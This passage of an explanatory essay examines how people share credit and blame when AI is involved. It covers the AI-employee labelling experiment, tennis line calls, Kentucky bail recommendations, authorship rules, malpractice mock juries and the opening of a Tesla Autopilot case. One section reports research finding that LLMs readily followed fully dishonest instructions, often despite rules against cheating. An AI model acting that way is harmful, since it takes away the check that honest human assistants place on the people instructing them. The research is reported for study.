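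They scored accuracy with a measure called F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors a manager found) and precision (the share of flagged passages that really were errors):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Wiles and colleagues also asked managers whether they wanted somebody else to review the documents again. When asking carried no penalty, 98% of managers in the AI tool group said yes, so the researchers used a second version in which managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI.

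Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The pattern was different among managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool → AI employee | AI already on the chart: AI tool → AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Planted errors found | 41% → 41% | 37% → 30% |
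| Asked for another review at a price | 46% → 48% | 50% → 72% |
| Accountability: the manager | 59 → 58 | 51 → 42 |
| Accountability: the AI | 14 → 17 | 19 → 27 |

(The second figure in each pair adds the estimated effect to the average for the AI tool.)

In that subgroup, accuracy, measured by F1, fell by 16%, and requests for another review rose by 44%. Wiles and colleagues describe the 16% as a drop in "error catching", but the number of errors found fell by slightly more, about 19%.

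The 95% confidence interval for the average result runs from a fall of about 4 points in F1 to a rise of about 3, so the label can't have had a large effect on managers in general. Press coverage often leaves this out. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors, and *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes the effect as if it applied to everyone. So does a summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by some of the researchers.

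### Is the subgroup result real?

Wiles and colleagues preregistered the experiment, but this subgroup was probably not its main focus. The public record, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes. The characteristics to balance across groups are the manager's field, how often they review others' work and how often they use AI. The record doesn't mention organization charts, though the full analysis plan is not public. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, Heil (2026) reports that this split was not the primary one the researchers preregistered. The later version has the same pattern, with 17% fewer errors detected.

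Wiles and colleagues asked about organization charts before the experiment, so the labels can't have influenced the answers. But if 23% of the final sample belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 of its managers saw each label. The published standard errors imply that the true fall in F1 could be between almost nothing and about 13 points. The rise in requests for review has the strongest statistical support (p ≈ 0.004 for the difference between the two kinds of organization). The shifts in accountability have the weakest, because for them that difference is significant only at the 10% level.

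Organizations that put AI on their org charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI than others, and their managers are more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the tech industry or firm size produced the same pattern, and none of them did. This makes those three explanations less likely, but other differences between the organizations could still explain the pattern.

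ALEX-3 was called an "employee" and had also been on the team for six months, while the tool was new to the manager. People may reasonably check a new tool more closely than a familiar one. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and in the same subgroup managers reviewed his work slightly more accurately than the tool's and asked for fewer extra reviews, though these estimates are imprecise. So neither the six months nor the word "employee" seems enough to explain the drop, but either could matter more when the employee is an AI.

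The researchers think this result, if it is real, comes from managers passing the work on. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles saying that these managers feel "it's already not my job", and the later version calls it a "hot potato" effect. Some of the data better fit a kinder explanation, which is that at least some of these managers seem to have known they had done a poor job and asked for help. Managers in this subgroup found only 30–37% of the errors on average, and under the rules, anyone below 50% was paid to ask for help. Their decisions about asking for another review also matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often under the AI employee label than under the tool label. This is different from dodging blame, but it is still a bad outcome for an employer, since a second person has to do work that the first could have done.

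There is little evidence that lower accountability *caused* the weaker checking. Managers assigned accountability after the review, so those who had done badly might have shifted some of it to the AI for that reason. The comparison by firm size is also hard to reconcile with a causal effect. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI (p < 0.01) but had almost no effect on managers' accuracy or requests for review. If feeling less responsible were enough to make people careless, those managers should also have caught fewer errors.

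The experiment also shows that people sometimes take a machine's work as seriously as a person's. Managers were equally accurate whether they thought the draft came from an AI tool or a human employee (an F1 of 0.48 either way). They kept 59 points of accountability for themselves when they thought the tool wrote the draft, and 56 when they thought an employee did. The difference isn't significant, but it is in the same direction as in the lending experiments.

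### Delegating to AI and blaming it afterward

The managers in Wiles and colleagues' study presumably wanted the documents to be right, but people who would rather not know what was done on their behalf have less reason to check. Tontrup and Sprigman point out in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* that people often hand selfish decisions to somebody else to feel less responsible, and an AI may serve the same purpose.

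In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. The preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal or train it on examples than when they had to tell it explicitly what to do. This happened both when people chose to delegate and when they were required to.

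When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask LLMs to cheat more than they asked other people to. But the LLMs were far more likely than human agents to follow fully dishonest instructions. Rules forbidding cheating on the specific task reduced this but usually didn't stop it.

Human assistants who refuse to cheat act as a check on their boss as well as on the work. Replacing them with an AI that usually complies removes the check on the boss, an effect the simple model leaves out. The loss would matter most where nobody else sees the instructions.

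The cheating result also fits with how observers assign blame. Henry got much less blame for asking the AI for money than for ordering it to hack a bank, so someone who wants the proceeds of cheating without the blame has a reason to set a goal and not look closely at how the AI meets it. This might not work if people found out, because Henry had no bad intentions when he made the vague request, and Kovacevic and colleagues' participants did not excuse people who chose not to know. Köbis and colleagues' participants may also have been protecting their opinion of themselves more than their reputation.

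People seem to judge themselves more gently than others when an AI is involved. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. In one version, the owner chose an "Assertive" driving mode and the car hit a pedestrian; in the other, the owner chose a "Chill" mode and the car stopped in time. Participants rated how good or bad the owner should feel and how much praise or blame the owner deserved, on scales from −50 to 50.

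| Outcome | Rating of self | Rating of Alex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hit a pedestrian | −32.6 | −36.0 | 3.4 |
| The car stopped in time | 16.3 | 14.6 | 1.7 |

The bias is real but small. Participants who judged themselves after an accident were still very negative, and only about 3 points kinder on a 100-point scale than those who judged Alex.

Participants also thought the car had more agency, such as the ability to sense its surroundings, when they imagined owning it (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Dong and Bocian use agency as a proxy for responsibility and argue that seeing more of it in the car explains the leniency. Their statistics for this first study don't support that explanation very well, because the part of the effect attributed to agency (1.31) is larger than the whole effect (0.39). That can't be right when the remaining part (1.21) is in the same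 direction.

The second study is a better test because Dong and Bocian varied the AI's responsibility instead of just measuring it. Participants judged someone who decided how to share money after advice from an AI. People were again more lenient toward themselves when the result was unfair, and the AI's responsibility seemed to explain this leniency. The bias did not reliably appear when the result was fair, so people may use the AI as an excuse more readily than they deny it credit. In the third study, participants extended the same leniency to members of their own group.

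This conflicts a little with the lending experiments, where having an AI partner raised people's own share of responsibility about as much as it raised Jo's. It fits better with the students who blamed ChatGPT for their own wrong answers.

Relying on an AI is a useful excuse only if other people accept it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) notes that less is known about how people punish someone who relied on an AI than about how they judge that person. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) provides some evidence from economic games in which participants could let an AI decide for them. When they could do so secretly, they did in 42% of cases, and they expected others to do it too.

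Those games provide no evidence that people resent delegation itself. Participants treated a partner about equally well whether the partner had chosen to delegate the decision to an AI or the AI had taken over at random (0.53 against 0.55 on an index of generosity, p = 0.42). They also rated delegating openly as more appropriate than not. Niszczota and Grützner's participants, by contrast, paid to punish LLM users, perhaps because those workers had earned money with less effort, while the players in the games were only making choices. If so, people may be less likely to be punished for delegating decisions than for delegating work.

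### Making reviewers answerable

One remedy is to make someone answer for the AI's mistakes. Wiles and colleagues cite older research showing that people who expect others to evaluate their judgments put more effort into examining the information behind them. They recommend giving every AI agent a human owner, setting minimum standards of review for important decisions, and designing requests for further review so that they add to careful checking instead of replacing it.

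A reviewer's incentive to check AI work depends heavily on what they are held accountable for. Almog's freelancers became less accurate when a specialist could see how much they relied on the AI. Reviewers who answer for missed errors have a reason to look for them, but if they answer for relying on AI, they have a reason to ignore its advice even when it is good.

In the simple model, naming an owner returns to that person the fifth of the blame that had moved to the AI. This raises the reward for preventing an error from 113 points to 130, which makes checking worthwhile again at a 5% error rate. But naming an owner doesn't restore the lost credit, and it doesn't help much once the AI is reliable. At a 1% error rate, a check gains the owner only 1 point and uses up 5.

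Adding reviewers could even weaken the incentive to check. Suppose an owner can share half the blame by asking a colleague to look at the draft too. The owner's reward for preventing an error falls to 87.5 points, and the check is worth only 3.5 points. The colleague, who assumes the owner has already read the draft, has little reason to read it closely either. Heil quotes a related point from the later version of Wiles and colleagues' paper, that a second review creates a record that the manager "did not sign off alone". Nearly every manager in the AI tool group asked for a second review when it was free, so an employer who offers free second reviews would probably pay for many of them. Wiles and colleagues did not measure whether a second reviewer would have caught what the first one missed.

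Planting errors might work better than adding reviewers. If an employer put a known error into 4% of an AI's drafts and scored reviewers on finding it, reviewers who faced 1% real errors would again face about 5% overall. That would make checking worth the effort. Before using a draft, the employer would remove any planted error the reviewer missed. This would keep reviewers as alert as a less reliable AI does, without the extra failures. But it would take time, and reviewers might learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

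Wiles and colleagues' experiment did not test any of these remedies, because it varied the label on the documents but not what a manager lost by missing an error. A direct test would vary both. It could use the same planted errors, make some managers sign the documents by name and lose part of a bonus for each error they miss, and measure whether the AI employee label still affects how many errors they catch. If it doesn't, the label probably affected checking by changing how accountable managers felt. If managers still catch fewer errors from ALEX-3, they may trust it more. Umpires and judges, whose mistakes are often public, already work under stronger pressure than these managers did.

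Employers could also offer more credit instead of threatening more blame. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a registered experiment at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the employees, chosen at random, receive recognition, visibility and chances of promotion as credit for the agents they create. In the model, this makes d smaller, which raises the reward for preventing an error. If these employees also correct their agents' mistakes more carefully, employers could encourage checking without giving people another reason to pass the work on.

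## Evidence from real workplaces: umpires, judges, managers and authors

In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. When a player does, a camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs where the ball landed, and a stadium screen shows everyone whether the officials were wrong. The technology is used to check people, the reverse of the "AI employee" experiment. But the officials are professionals working real matches, so tennis is a good place to study what people do when their mistakes become public.

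### Tennis officials who can be overruled

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 589 men's singles matches in which players could challenge calls with 109 in which they couldn't. Hawk-Eye was already recording the ball at some tournaments before challenges existed, so the researchers could judge both groups by the same standard. They used challenge records to work out what the officials had called before any correction. These are the mistakes for every 100 balls that landed within 10 cm of a line:

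| Mistake | Without challenges | With challenges, before correction | With challenges, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "in" when the ball was out | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Called "out" when the ball was in | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

There is no sign that officials relaxed once a machine could catch their mistakes. Their own errors fell by 1.4 per 100 calls. After adjustment for differences in ball speed, score and tournament, the fall was 1.1 and no longer statistically significant. If officials had kept making the same mistakes as before, 10.2 errors per 100 calls would have remained after challenges, instead of 9.0. So if the challenge system caused the change, about a quarter of the total improvement came from officials calling differently.

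Officials' mistakes changed more in type than in number. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time without challenges, and 8.6 percentage points more often with them. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points, though that drop could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, the shift toward calling "in" is statistically significant (p = 0.034).

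The rules give officials a possible reason to prefer mistakenly calling balls in. If they call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger normally wins the point and the match moves on. If they call a good ball out, they stop the rally unnecessarily, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which the players can also dispute.

Challenges overturned 34% of officials' wrong "in" calls but only 22% of their wrong "out" calls, so officials who only wanted to avoid being overruled should have started calling more balls out. As a rough estimate, if the two mistakes are equally likely on a close ball, being overruled on an "out" call would have to feel at least one and a half times as bad as being overruled on an "in" call to explain the shift toward "in" calls. People seem to care about what kind of public mistake they make as well as how many they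 make. The simple model of checking left this out because it gave every failure the same blame.

### Did the challenges cause the change?

Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and nearly all the matches without them came first, so something else could have changed in the meantime. Almog and colleagues found that shots were about as fast and as close to the lines in both groups. A leading official from the time told them that the training, the pool of officials and their instructions had stayed much the same, and that nobody had told officials to call more balls in. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15), though this comparison used far fewer matches.

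The best supporting evidence comes from within matches. Officials called more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and fewer after it overturned an "in" call. They reacted more strongly to a wrong "out" call, by about 9 percentage points per reversal. They also changed their calls more after a reversal than after a challenge that proved them right, so being overruled seems to have an effect beyond that of being scrutinized. However, players choose when to challenge, and an official having a bad day may attract more challenges and also change their calls for other reasons.

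Even if the challenges did cause the shift, officials may have been learning from Hawk-Eye rather than avoiding embarrassment. They called 43% of balls within 20 mm of a line "in" before challenges were introduced, and 49% afterward. If such balls land in and out about equally often, officials had been calling too many of them out, and may have learned from Hawk-Eye to call fewer out. The shift also grew over time, as it would if officials were learning. But learning should make officials more accurate, and their error rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. That is hard to explain unless they were also avoiding a particular kind of mistake.

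*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the tennis study that reported fewer errors overall and attributed the shift to the psychological toll of being overruled. The tennis study's November 2026 version is more cautious on both points. It lists learning, reputation, shame and the awkward decision about replays as possible explanations that the data can't separate. Hawk-Eye results did not count toward officials' formal grades for the first couple of years, so poor grades are unlikely to explain the shift.

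Lee and colleagues' own study is about Major League Baseball, which introduced a similar system in 2026. The umpire decides whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, which an automated system then checks. By late August, players had made 8,447 challenges and won 54% of them. After a call was overturned, umpires temporarily changed how they called pitches near the same edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. That looks more like a reaction to being corrected than lasting learning, although Lee and colleagues caution that the pattern fits more than one explanation. Over the season, umpires' calls moved toward the automated zone more than earlier trends predicted. But the league also redefined the strike zone that year, so umpires may have been following the new definition rather than protecting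 themselves.

### Judges with a recommendation to point to

If challenges make some mistakes more embarrassing, a recommendation might make some easier to excuse. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea with bail decisions in Kentucky. After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision within a few minutes. The judge can require a payment for release or be lenient and require none. Everyone can see the judge's mistake if a released defendant commits a crime, but not if a harmless person is kept in jail, because nobody finds out what that person would have done.

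Before the law changed, judges could already hear whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. The rating came from a checklist that added up points for things like missed court dates, so it was much simpler than today's AI. In June 2011, a new state law began recommending no money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The law did not change how the checklist worked, so if judges used the rating only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

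The law's recommendations raised the rate of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 15 percentage points, from about 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. A cause that affected all defendants equally, such as a general change in attitudes toward jailing people, therefore can't explain the increase.

Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, though, so Albright also compared people on either side of the cutoff between moderate risk (a score of 13 out of 24) and high risk (a score of 14). After the law, crossing the cutoff changed the rate of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Crossing it had already changed the rate by 6.5 points before the law, presumably in part because "high" sounds worse than "moderate". The remaining 6.2 points can be attributed to the recommendation, and are about 40% of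 the 16% rate of lenient bail among people who scored 14.

The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had been ignoring, so part of the effect could have come from new information. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the rating in about 80% of cases, based on the cutoff between low and moderate, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%. The uncertainty is wider than this range suggests, because the range leaves out sampling error and the data from before the law cover less than three months.

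More convincing evidence comes from a simpler check of defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could tell without a checklist that these defendants were low risk. The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about them, but it still raised the share of lenient decisions from 66% to about 81%.

### Was it about blame?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the state legislature, which chose the cutoff, and not with the checklist. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. By the same logic, a judge or prosecutor who departs from a recommendation can take more of the blame. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the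 official risk assessment.

These stories are suggestive, but the Kentucky data don't show whether voters or newspapers blamed judges less when they had followed the recommendation, or whether judges expected them to. The results fit Albright's model, which assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputations, but they would also fit several other explanations. Judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or taken the recommendation as a sign of what other judges considered reasonable. They may also have found it easier to follow the recommendation because overriding it meant giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

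Albright's wording has become more careful. The March 2024 draft put the effect at 50% for borderline cases, and another early version put it at 40%. Both said the results were consistent with "reputational cover". The 2025 version refers to reduced "liability", meaning mostly blame and political trouble. A newer summary says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", a phrase that also covers judges who just wanted to save time.

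Other research on courts gives the blame theory some support. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy under legal, bureaucratic and political pressure, so at least some judges think about how a score will look. A better test would use elections. Kentucky elects its district judges, and if recommendations protect them from blame, the effect should be largest shortly before an election. It should also be larger for charges that would make the news if the defendant offended again. Neither pattern would obviously be expected if judges followed recommendations out of respect for the legislature or to save time.

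The recommendation's effect is also easy to overstate. The American Constitution Society (2018) reviewed reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and found that they had little or no effect on how many people were locked up, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright, who measured whether judges required money bail, because some people who no longer had to pay would presumably have paid and gone home anyway.

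Whether protecting judges from blame for following an algorithm is bad depends on how good its recommendations are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges might decide better if they were a little less afraid to follow it. But the same protection would also cover a judge who, rather like Robin skimming the blog post, follows a bad recommendation without thinking.

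### Who managers and workers say is answerable

Kentucky's judges knew which rule they could point to. Many office workers don't know what would happen if an AI agent made a serious mistake. The software company Asana commissioned a survey of 2,025 workers, about half of them in the UK, and Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors* reports how they answered when it came to failures by AI agents:

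| Who is to blame | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| The end user | 20% |
| IT teams | 18% |
| The agent's creator | 9% |
| No one, or don't know | 39% |

The remaining 14% presumably gave other answers. The 39% figure combines workers who think no one is responsible for AI with workers who don't know who is, so it overstates how many believe nobody is. Those who don't know may just never have read the company's policy. The magazine also uses "accountable", "blame" and "responsible" interchangeably, so it isn't clear which one workers had in mind.

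Managers seem unsure as well. The *2026 AI Adoption Report*, by Wharton Human-AI Research and the consultancy GBK Collective (2026), covers large companies. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports that managers in the study found it unclear who should be held responsible as companies give AI more autonomy. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, a roundup of surveys for *Accounting Today*, found answers that included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. Much of this variety could come from the surveys themselves, because some people will choose "the board" if it is offered as an answer.

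Even a perfectly worded survey would be weak evidence of what happens after a failure. Its questions are about AI mistakes in general and leave out the details of a real failure, such as who wrote the prompt, who approved the result and who ignored a warning. In the experiments, those details determined whether people blamed the person or the AI. People's interests also change once something has gone wrong. A worker who says that users should take responsibility may feel differently when they are the user, as the students who blamed ChatGPT for their wrong answers did. A survey of ordinary workers also doesn't measure the opinions of the few senior managers who usually decide on reprimands and dismissals.

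It would be more useful to go back to the same companies after an AI failure and record who was reprimanded, moved or fired. The Wharton series can't easily do this. Its 2025 edition, *Accountable Acceleration*, explains that the series is a repeated cross-sectional study, which means it takes a new sample each year instead of following the same people. Companies may not have the records either. According to Startups Magazine, only 18% of organizations in the Asana survey measured their agents' errors.

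The surveys show uncertainty before anything has gone wrong, which may weaken the incentive to check. Asana advises treating agents "like teammates", with defined responsibilities. Defining responsibilities seems sensible, but treating agents as teammates is riskier, given how some managers reviewed the work of the "AI employee".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'*, describes a report in which Accenture and Wharton advise executives that people must own the outcomes however much of the work AI does. The report's advice isn't evidence of whether companies follow it. Lichtenberg also points out that, under this approach, one person could end up answering for a huge number of decisions that they never saw.

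### Authors who must be able to answer

Scientific journals have more explicit rules than most workplaces about who can get credit. In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, *Nature* announced that it would not accept an LLM as an author because authorship brings accountability, which an AI can't take on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, adopted the same position that year. Its rules ask an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to answer for the work. An AI can plausibly do the first two, but it can't meaningfully agree to answer for the work.

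Under these rules, a scientist who uses an LLM to draft a paper remains its author and is answerable for every error in it. Formally, the scientist loses no credit and sheds no blame, so there is no asymmetry between the two. Ordinary people divide authorship differently. Participants in the study by He and colleagues gave an AI an equal share of authorship for turning someone's notes into a text, while a journal would give it none. But journals control only who is listed as an author, and readers who learn that an LLM wrote most of a paper can still think less of the person named on it.

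The accountability argument for excluding AI from author lists has a weakness, because journals also list scientists who died before publication, and they can't answer for anything either. A defender of the rule could reply that those scientists were answerable while they did the work, and that their living coauthors can vouch for it now. That seems partly right, but it only requires someone on the list to be answerable, so it doesn't explain why an AI couldn't appear next to a person who accepts full responsibility. The better reason for leaving AI out may be practical, since coauthors could blame a listed AI and it couldn't object.

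The rule is harder to justify in mathematics. AI systems proved important theorems in 2026, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, so nobody has to vouch for the steps. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This can be tricky, but it is a much smaller job than taking responsibility for a medical trial. If accountability is the main reason for requiring a human author, that reason is weaker in mathematics than in almost any other field.

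Mathematicians have also been less strict about who is named as an author. Since the 1980s, Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as a coauthor on papers, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Mathematicians more commonly credit the person who built the program. In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. The published paper has one author, William McCune, who wrote EQP.

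Prizes for what an AI achieved have also gone to people who built it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, three of its builders received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold2 had learned from structures that thousands of biologists had worked out in the lab, but those biologists did not share the prize. Similarly, in the experiment on AI art, participants gave more of the money to the technologist and less to the artist when the AI seemed more autonomous.

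These precedents are hard to apply to a proof from a general-purpose AI. McCune knew which problem he was trying to solve and designed EQP for that kind of algebra. A large model may have hundreds of developers, most of whom may never have heard of the theorem. The person who typed in the problem might be an expert who spent months finding the right way to state it, or might have copied it from a list. The experiments suggest that people would want to give the expert much more credit, but the two would look the same in an author list.

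Prize committees may have some time to decide how to credit proofs produced with AI. Under rules that the Clay Mathematics Institute revised in 2018, a solution to one of its million-dollar problems can win only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof published in 2026 therefore could not win before 2028.

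## Mock juries, court cases and accident reports

Experiments with mock jurors directly test whether people blame someone less for following a recommendation, which the Kentucky bail data couldn't show. Most of these experiments use stories about doctors.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a much larger one (4,500 mg). Her doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

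Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples of Americans, Germans and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while American juries weigh the evidence themselves. These are the average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received:

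| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Larger | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger | Larger | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print 60.07 where the table has 6.07, but only 6.07 fits their other statistics.)

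In 2020, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points more reasonable for following the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave. They rated a doctor 0.68 points more reasonable for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI agreed. Participants therefore thought a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on an AI's advice was more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against it. Some legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law traditionally favors standard care.

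Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the American result has held up over time. The effect was in the same direction in 2023, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points among American participants, about a third as much as in 2020. That drop is too large to be chance, but the two studies seem to have worded the question a little differently, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Americans have become less impressed by AI. Among the German public, the AI's agreement made a difference of 0.30 points for the standard dose and almost none for the larger one.

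Participants rated reasonableness rather than giving verdicts, and all but one of the averages are above the middle of the scale, so a difference of 0.4 points might change few verdicts. Both studies also excluded many participants. Tobia and colleagues dropped about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though their results were similar with everyone included. In the later study, nearly half of the Americans either didn't finish or failed the checks.

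Hindsight probably explains part of the effect. When a doctor rejects the AI's advice and the patient is harmed, the AI appears to have been right. Participants may have been reacting to a doctor who ignored the right answer.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested that situation more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged lawsuits against radiologists. In one case the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. Bernstein and colleagues varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it makes mistakes. For the brain bleed, participants sided with the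 patient this often:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses things | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's case was much weaker when the AI found the bleed that the radiologist had missed. It was only slightly stronger when the AI missed the bleed too, and that six-point difference could easily be chance, since each group had at most a few hundred people.

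If the AI had flagged a share *q* of the bleeds that a radiologist then missed, patients would win about 75*q* + 50(1 − *q*) percent of the resulting cases, which is more than 56% once *q* is above roughly a quarter. A reasonably accurate AI could therefore make the radiologist more likely to lose a lawsuit over each remaining mistake. It should also prevent some mistakes, so the total number of lost lawsuits could still fall.

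The AI's finding is powerful evidence because it weakens the radiologist's usual defenses. Without AI, the patient's lawyer has to persuade the jury that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. The defense can call an expert to testify that the bleed was faint, or argue that it looks obvious only because everyone now knows it was there. An AI flag weakens both arguments, because the AI detected the bleed before anyone knew the outcome. The flag also shows that the radiologist received a warning and dismissed it. In the path model of blame, this is evidence that the radiologist could have prevented the harm, and it makes an oversight look more like a deliberate risk. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions store the AI's findings with the images, so this evidence may be permanent.

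A single flag can mislead a jury, though. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 45 of those and a tenth of the other 950. Of its 140 flags, 95 are false. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is right about two times out of three, but the jury hears only about the dismissal that went wrong.

Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. Bernstein thinks this is because people otherwise treat AI as close to infallible. That explains why knowing the error rates would make them more forgiving of a radiologist who disagreed with the AI. It doesn't explain as well why the share siding with the patient fell from 50% to 33% when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. If jurors thought the AI was nearly infallible, they should already have excused a radiologist for missing a bleed that it missed too. Perhaps jurors who see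 the error rates realize that some errors are normal when people or AI read scans.

Radiologists can also protect themselves by changing the order in which they work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 people, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always dismissed it. Participants sided with the patient 74.7% of the time when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. They did so only 52.9% of the time when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the result and again afterward, which is close to the figure for no AI in the first study. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the figures imply 41%.)

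This study comes closest so far to testing whether visible care protects an AI user from blame, which the Robin experiment couldn't test. The same wrong decision drew much less blame when the radiologist had plainly taken more care. The study can't separate the effect of the second look from that of the independent first opinion, and nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI also misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

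The easiest way for radiologists to protect themselves may be to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the serious consequences of disagreeing with an AI push radiologists to go along with it, which leads to unnecessary tests and worry for patients. Almog's freelancers, by contrast, ignored good advice because they didn't want to look dependent.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one, because the standard of care is still unsettled. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that failing to use a good AI at all may eventually count as negligence. In a European survey of radiologists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favored sharing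 responsibility with the manufacturer.

Real medical cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The best-documented verdicts come from cases involving cars.

### Benavides v. Tesla

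In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

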